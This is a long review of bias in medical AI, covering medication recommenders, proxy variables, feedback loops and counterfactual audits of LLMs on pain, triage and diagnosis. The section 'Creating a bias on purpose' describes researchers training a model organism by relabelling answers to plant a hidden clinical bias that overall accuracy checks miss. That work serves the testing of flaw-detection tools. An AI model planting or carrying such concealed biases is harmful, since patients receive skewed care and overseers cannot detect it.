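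The long tail consists of the many diseases, drugs and other items that each appear rarely in the data. Advice about them can be worse even if every doctor in the records was fair.

One reason is chance. Suppose 60% of all patients with a certain condition should get a drug, and their doctors always decide correctly. In a dataset with 1,000 such patients, the share recorded as getting the drug will almost always fall between 57% and 63%. In a dataset with ten, about a third of the time it will be 40% or lower, or 80% or higher.

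This gets worse when the group is small and the disease is rare. *Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied a part of MIMIC that included 2,014 Black adults. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, a model trained on those records would have about two Black adults with the disease to learn from.

Recommenders can also give biased advice because training reduces the average error over all patients. If ten patients in 10,000 have a rare disease and the model is wrong about all of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. The easiest way to reduce the average error is to get common cases right, so the model tends to suggest common drugs to people with uncommon problems. RAREMed is a medication recommender designed to work better for patients with rare diseases.

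The way many recommenders store what they learn has the same weakness. They represent each user by a list of numbers, p, and each item by another list, q, and calculate a score:

score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Training adjusts an item's numbers when someone in the data has used it. A drug that 10,000 patients took gets many adjustments, while one that five took gets few, so its score is less reliable. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) warn in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that models of this type can pass on or even amplify such imbalances.

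LLMs also handle medical jargon better when it appears more often in their training text, according to *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025). Much of the jargon in clinical notes is rare in the training text.

### Working out identity after deletion

Removing inputs such as race and sex can help. In the worked example, the model that could not distinguish the groups gave better advice. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) also cites research in which dropping selected inputs from a model with biased labels made it better at predicting the true target. But even after a developer deletes race and sex, a model can often infer them from the remaining data.

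Adam and colleagues tested this on nurses' notes from two hospitals, one in Boston and one in New York. They deleted words that stated a patient's race, along with New York neighbourhoods and hospitals that hinted at it, and trained models to predict whether each patient had identified as Black or white. Given one Black and one white patient, the best model correctly identified which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York, compared with 50% for guessing.

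Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients and appeared more often in their notes. Other clues were harder to justify. Words such as "pale" and "bruising" pointed to white patients, possibly because nurses missed these signs on darker skin. The notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. Adding "loving and caring" to a description of one Black patient's family changed the prediction to white.

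When the researchers deleted more words, removing the 25 most revealing ones for each race, the Boston score fell only from 83% to 73%. Forty-two doctors read ten notes each and identified the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time, and they described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. A doctor who checks a model's reasoning would therefore probably not notice that it relies on race.

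The same researchers then simulated the effect on treatment. They took real notes from equal numbers of Black and white patients, gave half of each group an invented condition, and assigned its treatment more often to the white patients. A model trained on the notes and the condition, but not on race, recommended the treatment less often to Black patients. A 10-point gap in the assigned treatments produced a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap produced one of nearly 10 points. The model's gaps were smaller probably because it inferred race imperfectly. Because the treatment was invented, the experiment shows that bias can pass through the notes, but not how much passes through them in a real hospital.

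An imperfect clue to a patient's group can also widen a gap. Suppose a certain word appears in the notes of 80% of group A and 20% of group B in the worked example. A model that relies on the word learns a probability of 0.84 for patients whose notes contain it and 0.66 for the rest. The average probabilities for the two groups then differ by 11 points, compared with the doctors' gap of 30. But if the software recommends the drug only when the probability is at least 0.7, it recommends it to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap of 60 points.

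LLMs also react to indirect details about a patient. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, added 32 kinds of patient detail to emergency cases, each in a positive and a negative version. For some details, both versions changed how ill the models rated the patient. This looks more like a general sensitivity to irrelevant information than a consistent prejudice, but it can still lead to different advice for similar patients.

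### Learning from its own advice

When doctors follow a recommender's advice, that advice affects the records that developers use to train the next version, creating a feedback loop.

Suppose the software in the worked example uses a cut-off of 0.7, so it recommends the drug only to group A. Doctors follow it for half of their patients and keep their old habits for the other half. Treatment rises from 90% to 95% in group A and falls from 60% to 30% in group B. A model retrained on the new records learns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30. Now even a cut-off of 0.5 excludes group B, although it would have included both groups at the start.

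A feedback loop can also reduce bias. If the software had started with a cut-off of 0.5, it would have recommended the drug to everyone, raising treatment in group B to 80% and halving the gap between the groups to 15 points. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gave similarly mixed results. A loop in which recommendations changed users' opinions pushed two groups further apart, while a loop that kept updating the system's information about users' interests removed an error affecting one group.

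Accuracy may not reveal a harmful feedback loop. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), adding new human-labelled and model-labelled examples at each retraining made classifiers more accurate but also more biased. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example of a prediction that leads to the outcome it predicted. A model rates a patient as likely to die, so the clinical team chooses supportive care over life-saving treatment. The patient dies, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

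Recommenders that learn from clicks or bookings have a further problem, because people can respond only to what the software shows them. If a website never lists a certain doctor, nobody books that doctor through the site, and the lack of bookings looks like a lack of interest. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that using such responses as test data also distorts the evaluation. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how groups that get less relevant suggestions use a system less, which leaves it with less data about them. For example, a diet app that suggests unfamiliar food to some users may lose them before it has collected data on what they eat.

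Some developers want to build the feedback loop deliberately. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes a clinical recommender that learns when clinicians override it. Doctors could then correct bad advice, but if they rejected suggestions for strong pain relief more often for Black patients, the system would learn that bias too.

Software that writes medical records creates another feedback loop when new models train on those records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, report that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI. They trained a model on real medical text, had it write new text, trained a fresh copy on that text alone, and repeated this for four generations. In one experiment with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation,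 masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. Other experiments included generated medical images, and across the study the patients represented were increasingly middle-aged men.

This test was severe because each new model trained only on the previous one's output, and the radiology experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Real hospitals would mix AI-written and human-written records. In the same study, combining real data with a quality filter preserved much of the variety, but generating more text did not. Any damage would probably appear first in rare cases.

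### Do language models copy their training text?

Bias in an LLM is harder to trace because companies rarely disclose the original training text, as *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) notes. Researchers have therefore studied open models whose training text is public.

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial groups and sexes in the Pile, a public collection of English text used to train several models. White people were mentioned most often for 87 of the 89 diseases. For the 15 diseases with usable US figures, Indigenous people often had the highest real rate but were usually among the least mentioned in the text. The counts are rough, because "white" in "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white people.

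The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences stating that patients with a disease usually belong to a certain group. Models trained only on the Pile mostly followed its counts more closely than real disease rates, especially for sex. But the group a model ranked first for a disease often differed from the group with the highest count in the text, and larger models followed the text less closely on sex. These models' rankings had almost no correlation with real disease rates. The best of the other models tested reached a correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Qwen1.5 models' rankings varied by language, favouring Asian people in English and Chinese and Black people in Spanish and French.

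Later work also found that models can reverse associations in their training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examined an older language model trained on MIMIC-III notes. Soetan inserted different combinations of race and sex into 98 real sentences and measured how they changed the probability the model gave to words such as "refused". Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to those in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in the notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

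Soetan concludes that the model generated most of the bias itself, which seems too strong. If the model's associations had nothing to do with the notes, about 16 of the 32 would run in the opposite direction by chance, and the 21 that did is not far above that. ClinicalBERT also started from a model trained on general text, which could be the source of some associations.

Changing the training text changes a model's bias, but not always predictably. Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained nine models, one for each combination of three designs and three collections of text, and compared how likely each was to prescribe pain drugs, including opioids, when a case mentioned the patient's ethnicity, sex or age. Models trained on medical literature tended to overprescribe to Black patients, while those trained on general web text tended to underprescribe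 to them, particularly non-opioid drugs. Models with different designs also showed different biases after training on identical text, so the text does not fully determine the bias. These models were very small by current standards, and the researchers expect some of the effects to weaken in larger ones.

### Creating a bias on purpose

A more direct way to test for cause is to change the training examples and see whether a bias appears. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* with Llama 3.1, an open LLM, using the version with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

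The researchers chose three biases for the model: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment to young adults, and recommending low-intensity medication to Asian patients, whatever the clinical evidence. For each bias, they created 1,500 multiple-choice questions about patients with the chosen trait and marked the biased answer as correct. The biased answer was medically correct in about half of these questions. They also created 500 questions about other patients and marked the medically correct answers.

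They then tested the model on questions adapted from medical exams. The table shows how often it gave the biased answer before and after training. The after-training figures are averages over several settings of a training method that shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer.

| Bias | Patients with the trait, before | After | Other patients, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis diagnosis for women | 4% | 86% | 2% | 2% |
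| Aggressive treatment for young adults | 30% | 63% | 23% | 34% |
| Low-intensity medication for Asian patients | 26% | 65% | 24% | 26% |

Relabelling the answers was enough to create the bias. When the bias targeted women or Asian patients, advice to everyone else barely changed. Models trained this way that met the researchers' standard for each bias kept, on average, between 88% and 99% of the original model's accuracy on ordinary medical questions, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

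The experiment shows that biased labels can cause biased advice, but not that existing LLMs acquired their biases this way. The relabelling was also far more consistent than real medical records, because every training question about a woman had arthritis as the answer, whereas doctors treat many patients in a disadvantaged group properly. The researchers did not test weaker patterns. Their paper is mainly about building realistic model organisms for evaluating tools that look for hidden flaws. The best evidence here on weaker patterns is the simulation by Adam and colleagues, in which smaller gaps in treatment produced smaller gaps in advice.

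### Assistants that look up papers

Some AI assistants turn the user's question into a search of the medical literature, retrieve papers and base their answer on them. They therefore rely less on what the model learned in training, but their answers inherit any gaps in the literature.

The imaginary drug from the previous section prevented 4% of heart attacks in women but 16% in the trial as a whole. If Ana asks about it, the assistant may find the trial and correctly report the 16% figure, which is four times too high for her. Correcting it would require separate results for women, which the researchers may never have published.

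The choice of papers adds another filter. The medical collection that Maslenkova and colleagues built to train their models kept only English documents, and only articles whose licences allow commercial use. An assistant with a library built by the same rules would miss everything else. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) puts the English share of scientific output at about 98%, so an English-only rule removes few papers, but those may include studies of the patients whom English-language research covers least.

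Looking up papers can help an assistant with rare diseases, because it can find and use a single case report that would have little influence on a model during training. Searching the open web is riskier because Jia and colleagues found that a noticeable share of the online documents used to train LLMs supports disputed medical claims, which a model may repeat.

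## Do medication recommenders serve some patients worse than others?

Medication recommenders are less accurate for patients with unusual diagnoses, and they mostly miss drugs that doctors rarely prescribe. There is much less evidence on race and sex because developers seldom compare results by either. Researchers have tested LLMs more directly, and in a large November 2026 audit of pain treatment, the models did not detectably disadvantage Black patients or women.

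### What the software has to predict

In the standard task, the software receives the codes for a patient's diagnoses and procedures and predicts which drugs doctors prescribed. *Leave No Patient Behind* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a version of MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the Boston data, with 3,415 diagnosis codes, 1,072 procedure codes and 123 drugs. An average hospital visit had about 13 diagnoses and 13 drugs.

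Developers usually grade the predictions with the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = drugs on both lists / drugs on either list

In the earlier example, Ana takes five drugs and the model proposes four, three of them correctly. The two lists together contain six different drugs, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. A perfect match scores 1.

A second measure is the share of proposed drug pairs that have a known harmful interaction. Four drugs make six pairs, so one interacting pair gives a rate of 17%. The doctors' prescriptions in MIMIC have a rate of about 8%, probably in part because doctors sometimes accept an interaction and monitor the patient for it.

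The Jaccard index measures how closely the software's recommendations match doctors' prescriptions. It doesn't account for the dose or whether the drug helped, and leaving out insulin lowers the score as much as leaving out a laxative. The drug catalogues are also small because developers usually merge individual products into classes. The standard classification puts metformin, a cheap older diabetes drug, in the same class as the newer SGLT2 inhibitors. A model using these classes cannot reproduce the racial gap in access to newer diabetes drugs, but it cannot reveal or correct it either.

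The index can make equal advice look biased. Suppose two patients need the same five drugs, but doctors prescribed all five to one and only three to the other. Software that copies the doctors scores 1 for both. Software that suggests all five drugs to both scores 1 for the first patient and 0.6 for the second, so a test for accuracy gaps would flag the fairer system.

### Patients with rare diagnoses

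Zhao and colleagues built RAREMed in an early attempt to make medication recommenders fairer. They ranked patients by the rarest diagnosis on each record and split them into five equal groups. Patients with rarer diagnoses had more diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and their drugs were less common. Their cases were therefore harder, as well as rarer in the model's training data.

RAREMed's developers begin by training it on two tasks that do not use prescriptions. In the first, the model predicts whether a list of diagnoses and a list of procedures belong to the same patient. The developers create false pairs by replacing one of the lists with another patient's. In the second, the model compresses a whole record into a single list of numbers and then has to recover every code from it. A model that loses the rare codes does badly at this, so the task trains it to keep them. The developers then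 train the model to predict prescriptions, with a penalty for recommending drugs that interact. It recommends every drug with a predicted probability above 0.5.

RAREMed also processes diagnoses and procedures as one sequence, because the same procedure can indicate different things depending on the disease. Shock-wave treatment suggests a fairly healthy patient when used for kidney stones, but a severe case when used for an enlarged prostate.

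To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. These are the Jaccard scores on MIMIC-IV:

| Patients, by rarest diagnosis | Full RAREMed | Without pre-training | Diagnoses and procedures read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest fifth | 0.4773 | 0.4719 | 0.4773 |
| Second | 0.4702 | 0.4666 | 0.4707 |
| Third | 0.4592 | 0.4534 | 0.4558 |
| Fourth | 0.4544 | 0.4475 | 0.4485 |
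| Rarest fifth | 0.4521 | 0.4410 | 0.4423 |
| Gap between commonest and rarest | 0.0252 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 |

Pre-training helped every group, but it helped the rarest group about twice as much as the most common one, which closed nearly a fifth of the gap. Reading the two lists together helped the rarest group and made no difference to the most common. The researchers also tried showing the model patients with rare diagnoses more often during training, but this worked less well for both fairness and overall accuracy.

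The remaining gap is small. If the doctor and the model each list 13 drugs, the model matches about 8.4 of the doctor's choices for a patient in the most common group and 8.1 for one in the rarest. Pre-training added one matching drug for roughly every seven patients in the rarest group. A much larger problem is that nearly five of the model's 13 suggestions differ from the doctor's prescription in every group.

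These averages may hide worse results for some patients. The rarest group is a fifth of everyone in the data, so it probably includes many people whose condition specialists would not call rare. Zhao and colleagues also grouped patients only by rarity, not by race or sex. Rarity and race can overlap, since sickle cell disease is uncommon in most hospitals and in the United States mainly affects Black people, but the results do not show whether Black patients benefited.

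### Drugs that doctors rarely prescribe

DrugRec is a model designed to correct recommenders' tendency to suggest popular drugs too often. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Appendix of Debiased, Longitudinal and Coordinated Drug Recommendation through Multi-Visit Clinic Records*, compare it with an earlier model, COGNet, on a heart patient with three hospital visits. COGNet suggested quinolone antibiotics at every visit. Doctors had often prescribed these to other patients in the training data, but never to this one. DrugRec did not suggest them at any visit.

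DrugRec assumes that something missing from the records affects both a patient's symptoms and the drugs prescribed. For example, one ward might record fevers more carefully and also hand out antibiotics more freely. A model trained on its records would link fever to antibiotics more strongly than it should. DrugRec reduces such false links with a method from causal statistics called front-door adjustment:

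P(Y | do(s), m) = Σ P(Y | s′, r, m) × P(s′), added up over all symptoms s′

Here Y is the decision to recommend drug m, s is the patient's symptoms, and r is the model's summary of the patient's condition. "do(s)" means the effect of the symptoms themselves, with the hidden cause's influence removed. The formula keeps the patient's summary fixed, swaps in other symptoms, and averages the results, weighted by how common each symptom is, so a link between a symptom and a drug counts only if it runs through the patient's condition. In practice, DrugRec averages over a sample of five symptoms.

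On MIMIC-IV, DrugRec matched past prescriptions slightly better than COGNet (0.419 versus 0.413 on the Jaccard index) and had a lower rate of harmful drug interactions (4.0% versus 6.0%). But the hidden cause that DrugRec tries to correct for could also be a doctor's prejudice, and a better match with past prescriptions does not show that DrugRec removed the effect of that prejudice.

Patients with little hospital contact may benefit least from medication recommenders. The DrugRec study excluded patients with only one visit. DrugRec's worst result was for a patient with three diagnosis codes and one procedure, when the averages were about ten and four. It suggested 13 drugs, including three of the eight that doctors had prescribed. COGNet did worse, with 16 wrong suggestions. This is one case, but it fits the concern that sparse records lead to poor advice.

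More recently, *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced GenRxR, a system that uses an LLM to fill in the missing examples. For each rare drug, the LLM considers several real patients who never received it and picks the one for whom it would be most plausible. It then rewrites that patient's diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit. GenRxR trains on both the invented and real records, and learns to recommend drugs one at a time, starting with the rarest.

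The researchers divided the 112 drugs in MIMIC-III into four groups by how often they appeared. They scored each group with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100% for a perfect match:

| Model | Rarest quarter of drugs | Commonest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug (2021) | 2.3% | 68.7% |
| RAREMed (2024) | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5 (2025), a general LLM | 9.7% | 47.0% |
| COGNet (2022) | 15.8% | 73.0% |
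| GenRxR (2026) | about 20.6% | about 73.5% |

RAREMed scores low on rare drugs even though its developers designed it for patients with rare diseases. Its average patient takes many common drugs, so it can score fairly well for that patient while missing the unusual drug that the rare disease requires. GenRxR does better but still misses most rare drugs. It also suggests about 23 drugs per visit, while doctors prescribed about 20, and 8.3% of its drug pairs interact, compared with 6.4% for RAREMed.

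GPT-5's results depend heavily on the task. *RareLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends treatments for patients already diagnosed with a rare disease. The system looks up similar cases and information on 1,021 diseases before it answers. In 452 test cases, its first suggestion was appropriate 89.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5 and 71.0% to 81.9% for the other LLMs. GPT-5's score may differ from its score on MIMIC-III partly because this test measured whether a treatment was suitable, while MIMIC-III measures how well a model predicts everything that doctors at one hospital prescribed.

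RAREMed's developers grouped patients by diagnosis, DrugRec's grouped them by number of visits, and GenRxR's grouped drugs instead of patients. None of these comparisons shows whether a model works equally well for Black and white patients or for men and women. MIMIC records both race and sex, so developers could check this.

### A treatment planner with results by race and sex

One study of personalised treatment did make this comparison. *Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (Yao, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes LEON, a system in which an LLM proposes treatments for a patient using medical textbooks and databases. A predictive model scores the proposals, and the LLM uses the scores to improve the next ones. After up to 2,048 proposals, LEON selects one treatment. A second predictive model, which LEON cannot access, then estimates how the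 patient would do on that treatment.

For cancer, the estimate is the number of months until the patient needs another treatment or dies. The researchers tested 100 patients with each type of cancer:

| Patients | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 89.3 months (5 patients) | 32.8 months (42) |
| Women | 71.5 months (95) | 32.7 months (58) |
| White | 73.9 months (66) | 32.5 months (62) |
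| Non-white | 69.6 months (34) | 33.1 months (38) |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Yao and colleagues conclude that LEON is unlikely to be significantly biased by gender or race. That conclusion is too strong for breast cancer, where there were only five men and the standard errors allow for non-white patients doing anywhere from about 17 months worse to about 9 months better. The evidence is better for lung cancer, where the same calculation rules out a racial gap of more than about two months in either direction.

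Both results depend on the second predictive model being right. It estimated about 72 months for breast cancer patients under LEON's plans and about 30 months under the treatments they received. An improvement that large probably reflects some error in the model. If the error is larger for one group of patients, the fairness check could miss a real gap or show a false one.

### Do LLMs treat pain differently by race or sex?

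Counterfactual audits can test LLMs more directly, and pain is a natural subject because of the unequal treatment described earlier. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. They ran some models with different settings, which gave 24 configurations and 58,080 answers.

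The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on pain relief. Each case appeared with eight identities, covering men and women who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. One version stated the patient's race and sex, while the other gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker, although some cases still had pronouns that revealed sex. The researchers compared the models' responses for each identity with those for a white man in the same case.

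The researchers used six short cases they had drafted with an LLM and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. In a pilot, the six cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. The researchers then replaced the score with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing, so that the models had to estimate the pain themselves.

Across 1,386 comparisons, no difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points, well below the change of about two points that matters to patients with chronic pain. Women's ratings were not consistently higher or lower than men's.

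The small differences by race mostly favoured Black patients. When the text stated race, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients', typically by 0.03 points. Six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest treatment difference among them was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning mode, which offered opioids to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men. The pattern was weaker when only a name indicated race. Young and Matthews suggest that developers may have trained models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but did not test this.

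Human doctors show larger gaps, in the opposite direction. In the emergency visits described earlier, Black patients got an opioid 8 percentage points less often than white patients. In a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men got an opioid, although they reported similar pain. In 170 of the audit's 238 Q-Pain comparisons, the difference in opioid offers was within 5 points even after allowing for chance, which rules out gaps this large. The six other cases were too few to rule out differences of about 20 points.

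The Q-Pain cases may have made bias harder to find. The expert answer to all 50 is to offer an opioid at a low dose, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95% of white men. In those configurations, other groups could hardly be offered opioids more often, and few decisions were close enough for a slight bias to change them. Cases where the right treatment is less clear, such as back pain that might respond to ibuprofen, would be a better test.

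The audit also shows that a careless test can easily produce a false finding. One model, Gemma 3, gave white men slightly lower pain ratings than every other group, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got ratings similar to everyone else's. Across the audit, changing the patient's identity changed the answers more often than repeating the same question did, typically by half a percentage point.

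The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, one small model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. The same Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers ran it through an online service instead of on their own computer. If hospitals in richer and poorer areas choose different software, their patients could get different pain treatment even if each model treats all its patients alike.

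Newer models seem to be less biased on this task. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender in the original Q-Pain experiment, while a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases from MIMIC-IV found no such effect. The commercial models in the 2026 audit were small, cheap models from 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. The audit also used short cases and brief answers, whereas a patient's full record contains many more clues to identity.

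### Does a patient's social background change predicted side effects?

LLMs may react more strongly to a patient's circumstances than to race. In *Robust or Suggestible?*, Liu, Zhang and Bala (2025) used 1,000 reports of side effects in cancer patients from a US Food and Drug Administration database. They gave two models each patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, and asked whether the reported side effect would happen. They then added one of 25 descriptions about topics such as education, housing, insurance and language, but not race.

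These are the shares of cases in which the models answered yes when told to take the role of a general practitioner:

| Description of the patient | GPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless | 76.3% | 73.0% |
| Homeowner | 51.8% | 50.1% |
| Did not finish high school | 59.8% | 73.7% |
| Postgraduate degree | 54.8% | 45.9% |
| No insurance | 58.1% | 66.9% |
| Private insurance | 49.6% | 49.1% |
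| Speaks Arabic at home | 68.6% | 60.6% |
| Speaks English at home | 67.0% | 40.8% |

The study treats these figures as accuracy and reports that disadvantaged patients often got more accurate predictions. This is misleading because every case came from a report of a side effect that had happened, so the correct answer was always yes. A model that predicted side effects for every homeless patient would score 100% for them. Without patients who had no side effects, the study cannot show which group got better predictions, but it does show that the patient descriptions changed the answers.

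Some of the models' explanations were implausible. Bio-Medical-Llama attributed hair loss after chemotherapy partly to the patient being a high school graduate. GPT-4o predicted fewer accidental overdoses for homeowners and gave their stable surroundings as the reason. Housing can matter to treatment, for example if a patient has nowhere to store a drug safely, but it should not change the risk of most side effects.

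The wording of the questions probably enlarged the differences. Each question gave the models "yes" as the answer without the description, then instructed them to reconsider strictly in light of it. A doctor's ordinary question would put less pressure on the model to use such a detail. If the same tendency appeared in practice, a doctor might withhold a strong cancer drug from a homeless patient because the predicted risk looked too high, or prescribe it and monitor the patient more closely.

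## Does AI advice on diagnosis, tests and urgency depend on who the patient is?

LLMs change their advice on diagnosis, tests and urgency when researchers change only the patient's race, sex, income or housing. Most of the changes are small, and their direction varies with the model and the task. The most consistent finding is that models recommend mental health assessments much more often for patients described as homeless or transgender. Most of these studies have no independent record of what the patient needed, so it is hard to tell whether the changed advice is worse.

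### Mental health referrals and extra tests

Omar and colleagues (2025) ran the largest counterfactual audit of emergency cases, published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 cases, half real and half synthetic, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's stated background. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an article from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of the researchers work.

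According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026), the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was medically warranted. They recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Extra care can be harmful, because an unnecessary procedure exposes the patient to its risks for no benefit.

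The same pattern appeared in gastroenterology. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten LLMs on 100 invented patients with digestive complaints. Each case had 33 versions that gave the patient a sociodemographic identity and one that did not. For every version, the models judged whether the bowel disease was functional (tests show no physical damage) and whether the patient needed more tests, an endoscopy or a referral for mental health care.

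The answers differed most on mental health. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for patients whose background was not stated, 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women, 1.49 times for people on low incomes and 1.48 times for unemployed people. If the models referred 20% of patients with no stated background, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean referring 29% of homeless Black patients. The models answered each question separately, so a mental health referral did not replace an endoscopy. But a doctor who reads such a suggestion may start to doubt that the stomach pain has a physical cause.

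*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* (2026) describes a commercial-style assistant that bases its answers on published medical papers. Its advice on urgency, tests and treatment for emergency patients stayed consistent across 20 identity labels, but its advice on mental health screening still varied. It recommended screening in 9% of answers when the case mentioned no identity, 22% to 24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women, and 78% to 87% for homeless patients.

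Some of this extra screening could be justified, because depression and other mental illnesses are more common among homeless and transgender people. But that would not explain why the screening rate for Black transgender women was about twice the rate for transgender patients generally. A single word about housing also probably should not raise the rate from 9% to about 80% when the symptoms are the same.

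### Diagnosis and insurance in three Chinese models

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the Chinese LLMs Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan on 19 cases from a medical teaching collection. Each case had 32 versions, one for every combination of sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), schooling, income and insurance. Each model listed its ten most likely diagnoses 25 times for every version, and the researchers compared these lists with one from experts.

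In 11 of the 19 cases, changing one detail about the patient significantly moved the experts' first choice up or down the list. Sex mattered in eight cases, ethnicity in seven, income in five, schooling in three and insurance in two. Insured patients got the better diagnosis in both cases where insurance mattered, but no other group consistently did.

One emergency case shows why the results are hard to score. The experts ranked acid reflux as the most likely diagnosis and pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung, third. The models ranked reflux higher for women than for men (an average position of 3.2 against 4.0) and the clot higher for men (5.7 against 6.4). Women therefore got the more accurate list, but if a woman with similar symptoms did have a clot, the same tendency would put her in more danger than a man.

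The typical shift was less than half a place in a list of ten, which would rarely change what a doctor did. A few shifts were much larger. In a case of panic attack, Qwen put the right diagnosis in its top three in 98% of answers about patients who had only been to primary school, compared with 31% for university graduates.

Insurance had a clearer effect on where the models sent patients. They recommended another hospital or clinic 4.5 percentage points more often for people without insurance, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. Qwen accounted for most of the difference. Liu, Zheng and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat, since Chinese hospitals risk losing money on patients who cannot pay. They found no significant difference in recommendations for advanced scans, whereas Omar and colleagues found that high-income patients got more of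 them.

### Emergency urgency for women and men

Emergency department staff use triage to decide which patients need care soonest. Most US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). A change of one level can mean a much longer wait.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested whether LLMs assign these levels differently to women and men. The researchers built 9,346 pairs of cases from emergency records at the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC. The cases in each pair had the same complaint, vital signs, history and medications but differed in sex and first name. Five LLMs assessed the cases under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 ratings.

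The table shows how often the two ratings in a pair differed under ordinary instructions, and which version the model rated as less urgent. The last column shows how often they differed when the researchers removed the name, age and sex from both versions.

| Model | Ratings differed | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Ratings differed with identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
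| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews set a 5% threshold for random variation in advance and conclude that all five models are sensitive to gender because all five exceeded it. The last column casts doubt on that conclusion. With the name, age and sex removed, the two versions of a pair should be identical, so any remaining difference in ratings is due to chance. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron rated these identical versions differently about as often as they did the versions that differed in gender, or more often. Removing age may have made some models less stable, so this is only a rough guide to chance variation. The researchers measured chance variation directly only in Gemini, by running 500 cases twice, and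 found a difference in 0.4% of them.

The direction of the differences is better evidence of bias, because chance should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and removing identity lowered that ratio to 1.00. Gemini's ratio was 1.34. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral were close to even, and Nemotron was slightly less favourable to men. *EQUITRIAGE* calls these under-triage ratios, but they compare two versions of one patient and do not show that either rating was too low.

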